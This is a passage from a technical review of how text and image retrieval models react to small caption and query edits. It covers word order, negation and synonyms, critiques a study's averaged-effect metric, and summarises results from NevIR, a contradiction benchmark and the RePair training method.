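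Lymperaiou and Stamou suggest that the models tolerate reordering because they average the embeddings of all the tokens in a sentence. An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Order still has some influence, because each token's embedding also reflects its position and its neighbours.

CLIP was similarly insensitive to adpositions and noun order, both when searching for images with a caption and when searching for captions with an image. Making verbs more specific had the strongest effect of all edits in caption search and the second strongest in image search. Colour changes were also among the most influential, more so than for the text models. One likely reason is that a photo always shows the colour of the dog, while the other four captions may not mention it.

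### Whether dividing by word count is fair

Recall can't fall by more than 100 percent, so an edit that only lowers it can't score above $10^5/n$, where $n$ is the number of words edited. This cap is lower for more common parts of speech. The captions average 3.18 nouns, 1.43 adpositions, 1.22 verbs and 0.98 adjectives each. With 8,000 captions, the cap is about 3.9 for nouns and 12.7 for adjectives. If deleting all the nouns and deleting all the adjectives each reduced recall to zero, the adjectives would appear to be about three times as important.

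The figure of 8,000 is an inference. The 2022 study used Flickr collections of roughly 8,000 and 30,000 images, but with 30,000 captions the cap for nouns would be about 1, well below the published scores.

The gap between noun order and adjectives narrows when the scores are converted back into falls in recall. For all-distilroberta, the first model in the paper's tables, reordering the nouns scored 0.40 and deleting the adjectives scored 1.64. With 8,000 captions, these scores correspond to falls of about 10 and 13 percent, so noun order matters nearly as much overall as the presence of adjectives. The finding that adpositions matter little is better supported, since replacing them all lowered recall by only about 2 percent.

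Saturation also casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that singular nouns influence the models more than plural ones. Suppose the captions contain 25,000 nouns, of which 18,000 are singular. Replacing the singular ones lowers recall by 72 percent, and replacing all of them lowers it by 80 percent. The ACE is 4.0 for the singular nouns and 3.2 for all nouns, even though replacing all nouns lowers recall more. The plurals seem unimportant because little recall was left to lose once the singulars had been replaced. The deletion results also provide little support for a bias towards singulars, since deleting only singular nouns scored about the same as deleting all nouns. Replacing only the plurals would be a more direct test.

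ACE is fairer for comparing models on the same edit, because $n$ is then the same, but the models still start from different recall. The model with the highest verb scores, nq-distilbert, had the lowest Recall@1 on the smaller Flickr collection in the 2022 study, 0.33, while the best model had 0.57. Losing 0.10 would be a relative fall of 31 percent for nq-distilbert and 18 percent for the best model. Reporting recall before and after each edit, with the same number of words changed for each part of speech, would avoid most of these problems.

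### Captions and web searches

The insensitivity to word order seems to carry over from captions, which are full sentences about visible things, to web searches, many of which are short lists of keywords. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators* (2021) swapped two random words in each of 43 web queries, turning "what is durable medical equipment consist of" into "medical is durable what equipment consist of". Ranking quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.645 to 0.635 for a BERT ranker and from 0.700 to 0.697 for monoT5. Replacing a word with a synonym lowered BERT's score to 0.472, even though only 27 of the queries received a usable synonym.

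A ranking can therefore stay the same when edits turn the text into nonsense, yet change when a word is replaced with one of similar meaning. How far an edit moves the embedding evidently doesn't depend on how much it changes the meaning for a reader.

When Li and colleagues swapped two words in questions from the Natural Questions collection, the older retriever Contriever lost only about 3 percent of its ranking quality, while several newer retrievers built on large language models lost more. A possible explanation is that these models mostly process text from left to right, so a swap changes the context of every word after it. The researchers tested this by retraining a small Qwen retriever to process text in both directions, but this did little to improve its robustness.

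They also removed all stopwords, common words such as "the", "is" and "in", which is roughly equivalent to deleting adpositions. On MS MARCO, where queries average six words, every model lost between 3 and 10 percent. On Natural Questions, BGE-M3 lost about 20 percent. So the finding that small function words don't matter depends on the model and the kind of query.

Ignoring word order is right for many keyword searches, since "carotid cavernous fistula treatment" and "treatment carotid cavernous fistula" are the same request. To show that a model ignores something it should account for, a test needs two documents with different meanings and a way to tell which one the model ranks higher.

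### Small edits that reverse the meaning

*NevIR* (2023) provides such a test for negation. It pairs two documents that differ only by a negation and gives each its own query. A model passes only if it ranks the right document higher for both queries, so guessing gives 25 percent, as *Reproducing NevIR* (2025) also states. Models that read the query and document together did slightly better than guessing, and all other kinds did worse. A model that ignores the negation can do much worse than guessing because it ranks the same document higher for both queries and so fails the pair.

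Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, built a larger test from existing search collections. A language model found the passage in a document that supported a claim and rewrote it to support the opposite. For example, it changed "will return to normal" to "often remains elevated" in a sentence about a child's white blood cell count. The researchers made about 63,000 pairs of original and edited documents this way, then checked which document in each pair got the higher score for the original search topic.

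| Share of the document changed | BM25 prefers original | Qwen3 prefers original | Jina prefers original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | 84% | 58% | 56% |
| Over 25% | 61% | 61% | 55% |
| All pairs | 69% | 56% | 52% |

The recent dense retrievers Qwen3 and Jina have preferences close to chance, and each model's two scores typically differ by about 0.01. These short edits change the meaning a lot, so they show the same thing as replacing all the nouns in a caption, but with realistic text.

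BM25 scores the original higher whenever an edit removes a query word or makes the document slightly longer, so its 84 percent doesn't show that it accounts for negation. Search topics also usually don't favor one claim over the other. Giving both documents nearly the same score is reasonable for a general search about white blood cell counts, but it is a problem when the searcher wants evidence for one of the two claims.

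Two people checked 120 of the pairs. One judged that the edited document no longer supported the original claim in 88 percent of cases, and the other in only 58 percent, so some pairs may have similar scores because the edited document still partly supports the original claim.

### Why training doesn't easily fix this

One could train a retriever on sentences with small but important differences, such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, argue that this conflicts with what the embeddings are for. A text about two things should be close to other texts about either of them, which pushes its embedding towards their normalised sum:

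$$e(x_1 x_2) \approx \frac{e(x_1) + e(x_2)}{\|e(x_1) + e(x_2)\|}$$

The sum is the same in either order, so it can't record who bit whom.

Ralev and colleagues trained four models with and without such sentence pairs. The extra training made the models better at separating sentences that differed in a negation or a spatial relation, but helped less with word order. It also lowered ranking quality on other search tasks by 8 to 9 percent for three models and by 40 percent for the fourth. They recommend using embeddings only to find candidates, then comparing the query and each candidate token by token. This comparison has to be trained for the purpose, because matching each query token with its most similar token in the document improved ordinary rankings but still gave near-misses very high scores.

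Some methods do not change the embeddings. For queries that exclude something, *E-SENS* (2026) lowers the scores of documents that match the excluded part. This also works with closed models, whose embeddings only the company can retrain.

### Training on a model's own mistakes

Small edits can also supply better training examples. *RePair* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a retrieval model's own errors. In one case, a search for someone "playing chess alone" returns a photo of several players. A language model first checks that the photo is a wrong answer. An image editor then changes only what is wrong, leaving a single player. It makes three versions, and RePair keeps the one whose embedding is closest to the original photo's. RePair edits captions in the same way, for example changing "skateboard" to "projector" when the picture shows people watching a projector.

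Each error therefore gives a right and a wrong answer that differ in one detail. Training pulls the right one towards the query and pushes the wrong one away. The table compares RePair with ordinary training of the same CLIP model. The first four rows show Recall@1, and the last two show how often the model ranks a correctly ordered caption above scrambled ones.

| Test | Ordinary training | RePair |
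|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K, finding captions | 87.87% | 90.13% |
| Flickr30K, finding images | 74.60% | 76.35% |
| COCO30K, finding captions | 60.54% | 62.64% |
| COCO30K, finding images | 44.15% | 46.11% |
| Word order, COCO captions | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| Word order, Flickr captions | 31.1% | 33.2% |

The gains depend on starting from the model's real errors. When the researchers edited examples chosen without regard to those errors, Recall@1 on COCO30K was 60.54 percent for captions and 43.69 percent for images, no better than with ordinary training. Using the wrong answers without repairing them helped very little.

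RePair improved ordinary retrieval, unlike the training that Ralev and colleagues tested. The two studies used different models and tasks, but RePair's examples also differ in that they come from confusions in actual searches. This may also be why RePair did so little for word order. A photo collection seldom contains both a dog biting a man and a man biting a dog, so a model that ignores word order rarely makes an error that RePair could use.
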